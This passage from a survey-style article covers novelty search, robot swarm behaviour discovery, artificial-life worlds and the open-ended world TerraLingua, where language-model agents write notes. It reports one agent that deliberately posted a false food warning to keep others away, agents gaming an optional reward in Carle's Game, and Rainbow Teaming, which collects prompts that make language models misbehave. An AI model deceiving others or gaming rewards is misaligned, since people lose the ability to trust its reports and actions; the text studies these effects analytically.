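The physical robot uses the collection of gaits to recover when its speed drops. It tries the gait that the simulation predicts will be fastest, measures the result, then adjusts its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. For instance, if a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. It repeats this until it has tried a gait that reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

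The researchers tested the robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. With this damage, a standard hand-designed gait moved the robot at about 0.04 metres per second. After adapting, the robot typically reached between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second. Adapting usually took eight trials and about 66 seconds, and 95% of runs took no more than 134 seconds. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because its designers made it for six working legs. A better comparison is a version that used the same trial-and-error method without the collection of gaits, and it did not find any working gait.

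Cully and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of behaviour characterisation doesn't always matter much. They tried other descriptions, including six features picked at random from a list of 63, and got much the same results. Selecting for speed within each cell may have made up for a poor choice of features. But in the harder mazes of *Quality Diversity*, some descriptions still kept quality-diversity algorithms from finding the best solutions.

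### Keeping some of the goal

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than goal-based search, and later work supports the warning. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that novelty alone does no better than fitness on tasks with many possible situations and actions. The likely reason, according to *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018), is that novelty search spends most of its effort on regions that will never lead anywhere promising. This happened on a small scale in the opened maze.

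Researchers therefore often combine novelty and fitness. The simplest method adds the two scores, giving each candidate a total of w times its novelty plus (1 − w) times its fitness, with w between 0 and 1. Another treats them as separate objectives and keeps the candidates that offer the best trade-offs. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) reports that both methods worked well on deceptive problems in earlier research, whereas a third, which penalised the novelty scores of candidates in the worse half for fitness, did not. One weakness of the third method is that a robot may well be in the worse half if it has to move away from the goal before reaching it.

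The best choice also depends on whether the designer needs a fast solution or an exact one. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with fitness found solutions that were more exact. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) applied the method to robot swarms.

### Exploration from a single distant goal

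A different objection comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent can explore well while pursuing a goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that gives an agent one target state, such as a position in a maze, but no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals. The agent still explores widely and learns skills before it first reaches the target.

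The algorithm represents each state s as a list of numbers, ψ(s), trained to help predict which states will follow which. The agent moves towards states whose lists resemble that of the goal, g, as measured by the product ψ(s) · ψ(g). At the start of training, nearly all states resemble the goal by this measure. As the agent keeps visiting an area without finding the goal, training makes the states there resemble it less, so unvisited areas become relatively more attractive. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble it, and the agent repeats the route.

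To check this explanation, Bastankhah and colleagues altered the representations directly. When they gave a patch of one room the same numbers as the goal, the agent often detoured through it, even when it went on to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite numbers, the agent avoided the room and found another way round. The agent also explored less effectively when they sent it to randomly chosen goals instead of a single one.

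This narrows Lehman and Stanley's argument. A fixed measure of progress misled the robots in the hard maze, because it gave a dead end the same high score however many robots had already got stuck there. The reinforcement learning agent also had a goal, but its measure of progress changed with experience, and until it found the goal it behaved rather like a novelty search. A goal therefore need not block discovery if the measure of progress can change in response to failures.

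The evidence comes mostly from small mazes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs. Bastankhah and colleagues studied only tasks that consist of reaching a state, and they have not proved how much experience the method needs. The method also assumes that the designer can name the target, which Stanley could not have done with the car because he didn't know he would find it.

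### Language models as judges of novelty

By 2026 researchers were applying these ideas to programs and text as well as robots. The algorithm in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves a population of language models alongside the tasks they have to solve. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses a quality-diversity search to collect many different prompts that make a language model misbehave. But *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, finds that most methods for generating scientific ideas with language models still implicitly assume a fixed objective.

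Novelty is harder to measure for a program than for a robot's final position. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares 15 language models as they improve solutions step by step. It defines a solution's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier one, which is the sparseness formula with k equal to 1. But the researchers had to define distance separately for each kind of task, comparing delivery routes by which stops were linked and equations by their outputs.

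Alternatively, a language model can judge whether two programs differ in a meaningful way, as in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026). Under its prompt, new algorithms, structures and features count as differences, while renamed variables, formatting and comments do not. The designer no longer needs a formula for distance, but the prompt now serves as the behaviour characterisation. Changed settings also count as new if they could affect performance, so a search could earn novelty by adjusting numbers.

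*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with models that can interpret images. The models chose which images to breed, published their favourites and rated one another's work, with no overall goal. At first the models published quickly and ended their sessions, so the researchers made every session last 20 generations.

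The results suggest that these models largely lack the ability to choose what is interesting. Earle and colleagues judge the human collection more evocative and more diverse. On their measure of visual variety, the models' standard collections scored 0.614, while collections bred by random choice scored 0.612. The models did produce pictures that looked more like recognisable objects. Prompting the models with a thousand different personalities raised visual variety to 0.665, but nondescript and noisy images also became more common in the collections.

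Both humans and models eventually bred a car. The published ancestors of one car bred by humans included a face, an eye and a frog. The models started from an abstract bird and reached a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

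## Finding out what a robot swarm can do before giving it a task

Lehman and Stanley used novelty search for a specific task, getting robots through mazes. *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (Brown, Turner and colleagues, 2016) used it without a task, with the aim of listing everything that a swarm, a large group of simple robots, could do together. With such a list, an engineer could look for dangerous behaviour before choosing a goal.

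Brown and colleagues start from the robots' hardware. They address the behaviour emergence problem, which is to find every collective behaviour that robots with given sensors, memory and motors can produce. Swarm researchers more often start from a behaviour they want and look for rules that produce it, or start from rules and try to predict the behaviour.

They write a robot's capabilities as C = ⟨S, M, A⟩, where S stands for its sensors, M for its memory and processing, and A for its motors. U(C) is the set of all controllers such a robot could run, E is the environment, and B is the set of collective behaviours. The function

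Φ : U(C) × E → B

takes a controller and an environment and gives the behaviour of the group. The solution to the problem is the image of Φ, which means every behaviour that at least one controller produces. In practice, researchers can find values of Φ only by running the robots or a simulation of them. The answer also depends on the environment, so a list made for an empty square room may be wrong for a corridor.

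### Two robots that look alike until they meet others

The simplest robot in these studies has two wheels, no memory, and one sensor that reports only whether another robot is straight ahead. Its controller is just four numbers: the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor detects nothing, and another pair for when it detects a robot. Speeds run from −1, full reverse, to 1, full speed ahead. If the wheels are a distance W apart and turn at speeds l and r, then

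forward speed = (l + r) / 2

turning rate = (r − l) / W

Dividing the first by the second gives the radius of the circle in which the robot drives.

Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, list settings that produce particular group behaviours in simulation. Two of them make a useful comparison:

| Wheel speeds, nothing ahead | Wheel speeds, robot ahead | One robot alone | Group of 24 |
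|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 and 0.3 | 1.0 and 1.0 | Backs round a circle of radius 0.2W | Evenly spaced, rotating ring |
| −0.3 and 0.1 | −0.4 and −0.3 | Backs round a circle of radius 0.25W | Robots spread out |

(The second group also contained robots with slightly different settings.)

A lone robot never detects another, so it never uses the second pair of numbers, and no test of a single robot would reveal their effect. Tested alone, these two robots would look almost identical apart from their speed. In a group, the first drives straight ahead when it detects another robot and, when it loses sight of that robot, turns left until it detects it again. When every robot does this, they can end up following each other in a ring. The second robot backs away from whatever it detects.

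### The first survey

Brown and colleagues simulated 30 of these robots in a walled square 50 robot-widths across, with no friction. They ran novelty search and described each group by five measurements:

- average speed
- scatter, the average squared distance of the robots from the centre of the group
- radial variance, how much their distances from the centre differ
- angular momentum, how much they move around the centre, with distant robots counting for more
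- group rotation, which is similar but ignores distance

In a perfect ring, for example, the robots rotate strongly and have a radial variance of zero.

The search produced an archive of 8,020 behaviours, far too many to watch, so the researchers used a program to arrange them on a two-dimensional map. They then divided the map into 2 to 10 clusters and watched the most central behaviour in each.

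Brown and colleagues found six kinds of behaviour. Five were collective: the robots formed a ring, gathered in a cluster, dispersed, followed the walls, or milled, which means circling a common centre without forming a perfect ring. In the sixth, each robot circled separately. Brown and colleagues believed that dispersal, wall following and milling were new for robots with a single one-bit sensor. Ants and fish also mill, but a well-known model of such groups assumes that each animal can sense its neighbours' positions and velocities.

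Other researchers had already found the ring while evolving robots to gather in one place, and had treated it as a dead end in their search. A survey with no target behaviour could list it as a behaviour in its own right.

However, the list depended on how the researchers divided the map. A second clustering method applied to the same archive returned many variations of the ring but no milling. Someone who used only that method might have concluded that these robots could not mill.

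Whether wall following is a separate behaviour is also debatable, because the robots may just be steering in a circle too large for the room. Brown and colleagues reply that the environment is part of the question, and that wall following looks different from the ring and produces different measurements. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the simulated walls having no friction.

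### Asking a person what looks alike

Hand-made measurements may not match what people notice. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, replaced them with a neural network that turns a picture of the robots' paths into five numbers. The network first trains without human help. A person then answers questions about which behaviours look alike, and training adjusts the network so that similar behaviours get similar numbers. In a typical comparison of this kind, there are three behaviours, a, p and n, of which the person considers a and p alike and n different. Training tries to make

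dist(a, p) < dist(a, n)

Novelty search then uses these distances. The person does not have to know in advance which behaviours are possible, only to recognise similarity.

Mattson and Brown also added filters to discard controllers that were unlikely to produce interesting behaviour. For example, a robot whose wheel speeds are the same whether or not it detects another robot cannot respond to the group, so simulating it would waste time.

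The evidence that searching with the new network finds more behaviours is mixed. Mattson and colleagues report that novelty search with the network did better than picking controllers at random. But in their tests on swarms with two types of robot, the best version using the network found 8.0 behaviours on average, while the best version using the five hand-made measurements found 8.7. Neither the network nor the measurements were designed for such swarms, and with only three trials of each version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

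A short list of behaviours for a complicated robot may be incomplete. A controller can ignore a sensor, so adding a second sensor should not reduce what a swarm can do. If a survey found fewer behaviours for robots with two sensors than for robots with one, it probably missed some because the search was harder.

### Mixed swarms

The search gets much harder when the robots differ. Mattson and colleagues studied mixed swarms of 24 robots of two types. Each swarm was defined by eight wheel speeds and a number for the proportion of each type. They allowed 21 values for each speed and five proportions, so there were 21⁸ × 5, or about 189 billion, possible swarms. Trying them all at one simulation per second would take nearly 6,000 years.

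Across all their experiments, the researchers found 23 behaviours, of which 18 were new for robots this simple. Many were combinations of known behaviours, such as one type milling while the other dispersed. Others would have been harder to guess. In "snake", a line of robots chases one or more robots of the other type, which back away when they detect it. In "containment", one type tries to spread out while the other encloses it.

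The researchers compared four ways of finding such behaviours. The automatic method ran novelty search, divided the resulting 5,000 behaviours into 20 clusters, and returned one behaviour from each. Their new method used novelty search without clustering. After each of 50 generations, it showed a person the three most novel behaviours, and the person saved any that seemed interesting and distinct. In the third method, the person looked at 150 randomly chosen swarms instead. The fourth method, Swarm Chemistry, resembles Picbreeder. A person picks one or two interesting swarms from a set of eight, and the program breeds the next set from them.

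| Method | Behaviours a person looked at | Distinct behaviours found, on average | Advantage of novelty search with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, best version | 20 | 8.7 | 91.4% |
| Random | 150 | about 12 | 38.8% |
| Swarm Chemistry | about 400, with repeats | about 13 | 28.15% |
| Novelty search with a person | 150 | 16.7 | – |

The averages for random search and Swarm Chemistry follow from the reported percentages.

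Mattson and colleagues suggest that the automatic method did badly because novelty search kept exploring disorderly behaviour. A crowd of wandering robots can keep producing new measurements without doing anything a person would call new, much as robots in the opened maze could always find another empty place to stop. These behaviours filled the archive. Clustering tends to pick examples from well-filled regions, so it returned many dull behaviours and missed rare ones. One behaviour, in which some robots patrol the walls while the others stay in the middle, apparently appeared only once among the more than 2,000 examples returned by all the automatic versions.

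The figures support this explanation for some descriptions of behaviour but not for others. With an off-the-shelf network trained to recognise ordinary photographs, about 66% of the examples from novelty search were dull, compared with 27% from clustering randomly chosen swarms. With Mattson and Brown's network, the shares were 48% and 34%. But with the five hand-made measurements, they were almost equal, at 35% and 34%. These measurements also produced the best automatic result.

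That version probably did worse for a simpler reason, which is that it returned only 20 examples. About a third of them were dull, so it could not have found more than about 13 behaviours even without repeats. The person working with novelty search saw 150 examples. Random search is the fairest comparison because the person saw 150 examples there too, so the 38.8% advantage over it is better evidence for the new method than the 91.4% advantage. The evidence is still limited, because each figure averages three trials and the researchers did the judging themselves.

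### Who decides what counts as different

Brown and colleagues accept that the boundaries between behaviours are subjective and that there may never be an objective way to draw them. Vega and Nowzari define a group behaviour as a label for some range of measurements, such as a low average speed. Someone could choose any number of measurements, and a group can fit several labels at once. Under this definition, a list of behaviours can be complete only for the labels people have chosen.

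Rings show how much the choice matters. Engineers at George Mason University and the University of Utah measure how circular a group is by

c = (d_max − d_min) / d_min

where d_max and d_min are the distances of the farthest and nearest robots from the centre. In Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, a group counted as a well-shaped circle if c was below 0.2. In Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025), *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, it had to be below 0.01. If the nearest robot is one metre from the centre, the farthest can be nearly 1.2 metres away under the first rule but less than 1.01 metres under the second.

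Automatic measures of similarity can rate near-opposite behaviours as more alike than two versions of the same behaviour. In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) took four sets of measurements from earlier research and tested them on six simulated behaviours. With one set, a standard similarity measure gave gathering and dispersing a score of 0.86, but two well-known kinds of flocking only 0.83. With the same measurements, a method designed for swarms clearly separated the flocking from the gathering. The choice of similarity measure affected the scores at least as much as the behaviours did.

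Jesus and Kuckling also trained a program to name the behaviour from half a second of movement. Its best accuracy was 49%, compared with about 17% for guessing. It sometimes confused the two kinds of flocking, which a person might reasonably count as one, but it also confused gathering with dispersing. A longer recording might have helped.

People's sense of what is interesting also has a weakness for a safety survey. A person looking for striking patterns may save the snake and discard a group in which one robot occasionally drives into a wall, though the collisions could matter more in a hospital corridor. None of these studies asked the judges to look for hazards.

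### From the simulator to the floor

All the surveys so far took place in simulation. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) were the first to test a survey's results on physical robots, in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*. They used eight small two-wheeled robots, which cost about $80 each, in a 170 by 142 cm arena.

The researchers began by measuring the robots and adjusting both the hardware and the simulator. The robots could drive at 20 cm per second, but at that speed they often failed to sense each other, so the researchers limited them to 9 cm per second in the simulator. They also added shields to stop the wheels from jamming in collisions, and adjusted the simulated friction until simulated collisions looked like real ones.

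They also trained a network to compare behaviours without any human answers. It received two copies of each of 6,000 simulated videos, cropped and rotated differently. Training made the network's output numbers similar for two copies of the same video and different for different videos. At the end, a person still had to say which of the ten behaviours from each survey were worth trying.

Surveys with this network and with the five hand-made measurements returned 30 controllers that produced a collective behaviour. Of these controllers, 20 worked on the physical robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts. The researchers then repeated the survey with a simulator that lacked most of the adjustments. Of the 18 controllers this survey returned, only 4 worked at the first attempt and 5 within three.

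Wall following and milling, two of the three behaviours that Brown and colleagues had reported as new, also appeared in the unadjusted simulator. Neither worked on the physical robots. Friction stopped the robots from sliding along walls, and when they tried to mill, they collided head-on and could not slip past each other. Mattson and colleagues conclude that, for these robots, both behaviours were artefacts of the simulator. Other robots might still manage them.

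The survey also missed real behaviours. The adjusted simulator allowed three: gathering, dispersing and forming a ring. Three runs with the hand-made measurements never found dispersal, and neither did three runs of the earlier method that learned from a person's answers. The new network found dispersal in all three runs but missed the ring in one. A survey can therefore miss one of three behaviours even for a robot with four settings, so a behaviour's absence from the list does not prove that it is impossible.

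The physical trials also tested only the behaviours that the simulator had predicted. Most of those predictions were right, but the trials could not show how many behaviours the real robots could produce that never appeared in simulation.

### Different numbers and broken robots

A survey covers the behaviours that some controller could produce, but an engineer also needs to know how the chosen controller will behave when conditions change. Vega and colleagues studied this in 2025 by keeping the controller the same and varying the number of robots, their speed, their turning rate and what they could see. They ran ten simulations for each combination and coloured a chart to show how often the robots formed a rotating ring.

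One controller makes each robot turn one way when it detects another robot and the other way when it doesn't. The same controller could produce a ring, a stretched ellipse, a jam of colliding robots or several separate groups. Rings appeared only in a narrow range of combinations of group size and field of view. The simulation predicted stable rings for both six and seven physical robots. Six robots formed one, but the ring of seven gradually fell apart. A second controller, which makes robots spread out evenly, was much more robust and worked in every physical trial.

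The amount of space also affects how a swarm behaves. In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024), simulated robots evolved to predict what their sensors would detect. On small, crowded grids they mostly bunched together, while larger grids produced more pairs, lines and dispersed groups.

Faults can lead to behaviours that a survey of identical, working robots would miss. In the 2024 experiments by Vega and colleagues, one faulty robot kept missing the robot in front of it and moving inwards, which broke up the ring. The researchers went back to the simulator and gave one robot a different controller. They found a setting that made that robot settle in the middle while the others circled it, and then reproduced this with physical robots. They say they would not have noticed the behaviour without the physical trials.

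This suggests that surveys of mixed swarms could help engineers anticipate the effects of sensor faults. A robot with a blocked sensor in effect runs a different controller from the rest, since it always acts as though nothing were ahead. Engineers could simulate a group with one or two such robots and look for new behaviours. They would need to check the results on physical robots, because in the same 2024 experiments only 5 of 9 physical trials of the ring controller matched the simulated outcome.

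### Surveys as part of a safety check

Surveys of this kind have so far been used more to discover behaviours than to improve safety. Mattson and colleagues leave the use of discovered behaviours in specific tasks to future research, and no one has yet measured how many accidents a survey would prevent. The method has also succeeded mainly with robots that have only a few settings. A controller with thousands of connection weights has far more possible behaviours, and a person could look at only a tiny fraction of them.

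*AERoS* (Eder, 2023) describes a formal six-stage safety process for swarms that instead starts by setting the scope and safety requirements, then covers data, modelling, verification and deployment. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses mathematical models, two levels of simulation and real robots to check a swarm that works in a public cloakroom, so that each kind of evidence can support or correct the others.

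Such checks can show whether a swarm meets a written requirement. A survey would be most useful before the requirements are written. For instance, the designers of a cloakroom swarm are more likely to write a rule against gathering in the doorway if they have already seen the robots gather.

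## Agents without a set goal, and whether they can be kept safe

Novelty search ignores progress toward a goal, but it still scores every candidate for novelty, and the designer has to choose what to measure. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to recreate the processes of living things in computers, have built worlds without scores, where programs or simulated creatures only have to survive and reproduce.

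### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the best-known of these worlds, Tierra. His paper *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) argues that selection by a designer's criteria can never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms cannot invent their own ways to succeed. Tierra's organisms are short programs that share a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Memory stands in for space, and processor time for energy. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Random errors produced mutants, and once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that had made many errors.

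Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour. The programs marked places in their own code with short patterns, such as 1100 for the start of the copying routine and 1110 for the end of the program. One kind of parasite arose when a single mutation turned the first pattern into the second. The mutated program found its "end" too early, measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying routine. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other but let them run each other's code, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine.

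Some programs with 79 instructions were immune to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas parasites could coexist indefinitely with the original program. A parasite with 51 instructions later evaded this immunity. A later page about Tierra, *immunity*, describes hosts and parasites alternately gaining the advantage.

Hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite started a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite never returned control, so from then on the parasite copied the hyper-parasite instead of itself. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, and some of their descendants could copy themselves only in groups, which cheats then invaded.

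Ray had not asked for any of this, but his rules influenced which programs did well. Programs took turns on the processor, and he set the length of a turn by

turn length = c · (program length)^p

where c is a constant. The original program executed 813 instructions to copy its 80, or about ten for each. If p is 0, all turns are equally long, so a program half as long can copy itself in about half as many turns. If p is 1, its turns are also half as long, and the advantage disappears. In experiments that favoured small programs, self-copying programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. A score for shortness would have had much the same effect.

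Ray also started evolution with a program that could already copy itself, which may not be necessary. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in which self-copying programs arose from interactions between random programs, without an explicit fitness function.

### Foraging and flocking in Polyworld

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes creatures that are more like animals. They move around a flat world, and each has a small neural network that receives an image of what is in front of the creature. The network controls a few basic actions, including eating, mating, fighting and turning. Every action uses energy, which creatures replace by eating food or each other.

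Early populations survived in crude ways. Some agents ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into food and partners often enough to survive. Others, which Yaeger calls "indolent cannibals", stayed close to their relatives, mating with them, killing them and eating them. These were most common when parents did not have to give their offspring any of their own energy, so every birth added free energy to the world. Sims's swimmers had also lived on free energy, but theirs came from an error in the physics rather than a rule about births.

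Once parents had to give up energy to produce offspring, the cannibals became rare. Yaeger tested whether they had depended on free food by removing the food that dead creatures left behind, and groups of cannibals still evolved. He concluded that their main benefit was having mates nearby.

Later creatures used their vision. Some fled when attacked, and others fought back. In the most recent simulation, creatures sought out food and circled it while eating, and small swarms moved together in a way that suggested flocking. Tens or hundreds of creatures showed each behaviour, but foraging and flocking appeared only in that simulation. Yaeger also describes behaviour only from simulations that produced a self-sustaining population, and some never did. His results show that such behaviour can evolve without a score that rewards it, but not how often it will.

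### Worlds that run out of new things

*Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) reports that innovation in Tierra "eventually peters out", and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that Tierra and similar systems do not really support open-ended evolution. If so, Tierra does not meet Ray's own definition of life, which included open-ended evolution.

The evidence for Polyworld is less direct. *Polyworld Movies* describes a run in which the creatures' neural complexity grew to about three times its usual peak, yet they never paid much attention to food. This shows that complexity can grow without progress, but the run used a fitness function, so it doesn't show that a world without one must stall.

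*TerraLingua* (2026) suggests that the classical systems often stall because their worlds give creatures too little to build on. TerraLingua is an attempt to provide more, using agents that can write.

### What TerraLingua's agents receive and leave behind

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 language-model agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy, uses one unit per time step, and can live for at most 100 steps. Agents gain energy by walking onto food, and they can give energy to each other or steal it. They can also use energy to produce offspring, which inherit the parent's personality with some random changes.

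At each step, the model receives the rules of the world, a list of what is nearby, messages from neighbours, and the agent's energy and remaining time. It also receives a short memory the agent wrote at the previous step, and scores for eight personality traits, such as agreeableness, dominance and fertility. In the standard version, the end of the instructions includes the statement "You have no set goal and are free to choose your own goals", followed by suggested goals including exploring, surviving, cooperating and fighting.

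Agents can leave notes, which the researchers call artifacts, on the grid. Other agents can read, rewrite, carry or destroy them, even after the agent that wrote them has died.

Most notes were greetings or lists of food locations. In others, agents divided the map into zones to avoid crowding, started a "collaboration wiki", and wrote survival guides that later agents extended. One agent left markers to find its own way, and others later used them to find food. Another falsely warned that there was little food in the south, hoping, according to its recorded reasoning, to keep others away. Late in one run, agents left one note ordering all agents to report to a particular square, others calling for independence, and another threatening to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission.

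### Measuring a world without a score

A single run can produce thousands of notes, so the researchers used other language models, from the Claude family, to study the records afterwards in a system they call the AI Anthropologist. It labels what agents and groups did, traces which earlier notes each new one drew on, and rates each note's novelty from 0 to 5 compared with earlier notes in the same run. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it came at the start of the run. The system never affects the world, so agents cannot adapt to its ratings.

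The researchers compared eight versions of the world, with five runs of each and a limit of 3,000 steps. Six of them gave these averages:

| Version | Difference from the standard version | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | No closing remarks about goals | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | Closing remarks urge agents to create | 108 | 9.62 |
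| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Inert | Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The other two versions removed the personalities and charged energy for each note.

The creative populations lasted barely longer than one lifetime because the agents kept writing and hardly ate or reproduced. Long memory did not help either. The researchers think that it overloaded the agents and that notes work better because they store knowledge outside any one agent.

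The inert version is the most useful control. Its longest chain of notes, each building on an earlier one, averaged 51, compared with 175 in the core version. Part of this difference follows from the design, since agents cannot extend a note they cannot read. For the same reason, 51 is surprisingly high. Ideas may have spread through messages, or the AI Anthropologist may have found connections that did not exist. The inert populations also lasted longest, so readable notes do not seem to have helped agents survive.

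The researchers conclude that the core version best supports a culture that builds on itself. They argue that agents in the abundant version, where the longest chain averaged 102 links, rarely built on earlier work. But those runs were only a quarter as long as the core version's. Dividing the average longest chain by the average run length gives about 24 links per 100 steps in the abundant version, 10 in the core version and 2 in the inert one. By this rough measure, chains in the abundant version grew no more slowly than in the core version, but had less time to grow.

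On average, about 41% of a community's members read a note from within it, compared with 6% of outsiders. However, the researchers identified communities by who met, talked and exchanged notes, so some of this difference follows from the definition. The length of the runs and the number of notes don't depend on such choices or on the AI Anthropologist's judgement, and they support the narrower conclusion that small changes to the agents' instructions and memory greatly affect how long a population lasts and how much it writes. No run exceeded 3,000 steps, so it is unknown whether TerraLingua would eventually stagnate as Tierra did.

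### POET and the Poietic Generator

TerraLingua contrasts its world with POET (2019), a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that have to cross them. The courses get harder as the agents improve, and there is no final course. TerraLingua argues that POET still serves a set objective, because it optimises agents to complete their tasks. This is fair with respect to each agent, because what counts as success on a course is known in advance, even though the courses themselves are not.

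Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, sorts multi-agent worlds by whether the agents compete or cooperate, and by whether the objective is fixed or emerges along the way:

| | Fixed objective | Emergent objective |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Chess, Go, poker | Markets with automated traders |
| Cooperative | Robot swarms with a set mission | The Poietic Generator |

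Auber considers the last of these combinations largely unexplored. The Poietic Generator, which he devised in 1986, gives each participant a small square of a shared picture. Everyone can see the whole picture but can change only their own square, and there is no theme or score. In a session at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, a homeless man left his square black. Everyone else soon rearranged their patterns around it.

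Since 2024, Auber has also run the device with language-model agents, in four phases:

1. He asked 25 agents to observe the picture and do something together. Each drew an elaborate design of its own, and the whole remained incoherent.
2. He gave nine agents a word limit. If an agent could not describe the picture within the limit, it had to copy a neighbour. Shared shapes soon appeared, and agents copied some neighbours more than others.
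3. He told the agents to maximise unexpectedness, U = C_w − C_d, where C_w is how complex the picture was to produce and C_d is how complex it is to describe. A recognisable face scores well because many pixels have to be right, yet one word describes it. Several agents together produced a scene that could be read as a cat drinking milk.
4. He also told them to predict how the picture would change, and showed everyone a ranking of the best predictors. Some agents became leaders whom others imitated, until a new pattern took over and the ranking changed.

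Auber concludes that hierarchy can emerge among equal agents without anyone prescribing it. He acknowledges that the ranking may have helped to create the hierarchy, but points out that some agents already attracted more imitation in the second phase, before there was a ranking. In that phase, though, agents were following his rule to copy their neighbours. The sessions lasted about an hour and involved 9 to 25 agents, and Auber calls the results suggestive.

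TerraLingua does not fit neatly into his table, because its agents can share energy or steal it.

### Where the goals come from

The third and fourth phases of Auber's experiment had objectives, since the agents had a quantity to maximise. Auber says that "no-goal game" is shorthand for the more exact claim that nobody specified how the final picture should look. A similar qualification applies to the other worlds.

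Ray's rules for processor time and deletion determined which programs survived in Tierra. Yaeger often started Polyworld with a temporary fitness function that rewarded eating, mating, moving and living out a full lifespan. He dropped the function once the population could sustain itself.

TerraLingua has no fitness function, but its agents have instructions and prior training, and both affected their behaviour. In the no-motivation version, which omitted the core version's remarks about having no set goal, agents wrote fewer than half as many notes, although their populations lasted almost as long. Telling agents they had no goal evidently changed what they did, perhaps because the same remarks listed things to try. Conflict was rare, which the researchers attribute to training that makes language models cooperative, even though they had added traits such as dominance to counteract this.

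An environment without rewards comes closer to having no goal, but it gives many learning algorithms nothing to learn from. In *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021), agents switch squares on and off in grids that follow rules like those of Conway's Game of Life. The environment always returns a reward of 0, and a public vote decides which results are interesting. Davis therefore supplies optional rewards, including one for patterns that travel across the grid. This brought back specification gaming, because some agents earned the reward by clearing the grid. The program then moved its estimate of the pattern's centre back to the middle and counted this as movement.

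All of these worlds have goals, but most have no final target. This makes their incentives harder to check, because a designer who writes a reward knows that agents may exploit it, but may not realise that they could also exploit an energy rule. Yaeger, for example, created an incentive by accident when he let agents give birth without using energy.

### The case that open-ended search is harder to control

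Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search has safety problems of its own. In an ordinary search, the designer tries to express an aim as a score. In an open-ended search, the incentive is only a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. For example, someone who wants intelligent agents might reward only survival and hope that intelligence helps them survive. In Polyworld, agents that ran at full speed survived without it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare such a designer to an economic regulator, who can change the rules but does not design the products.

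Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that small changes to the starting conditions can have large effects much later. In TerraLingua, a different closing paragraph in the instructions reduced the average run from 1,671 steps to 108. Large effects can still be predictable, and the creative populations died out early for a reason that designers could learn to anticipate. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that open-ended searches may have regularities of this kind, but they consider the evidence from biology mixed. Breeders needed only 30 generations to produce tame foxes, but when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, the toads caused ecological havoc without solving the problem.

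Agents may also form goals that match neither the incentive nor the designer's aim. The TerraLingua agent that posted the false food warning is a mild case. Its instructions invited it to choose its own goals, and it chose one that required deceiving its neighbours. Even if every agent had a harmless goal, the group could still behave badly, as groups of agents with ordinary tasks do.

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, take nearly the opposite view. They want simulated societies in which agents and their surroundings keep changing each other, and they call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced". They argue that a simulation with fixed tasks cannot show how real societies change, because the tasks prevent agents from inventing norms and institutions. They would treat some failures, such as made-up facts, as starting points for research instead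 of suppressing them.

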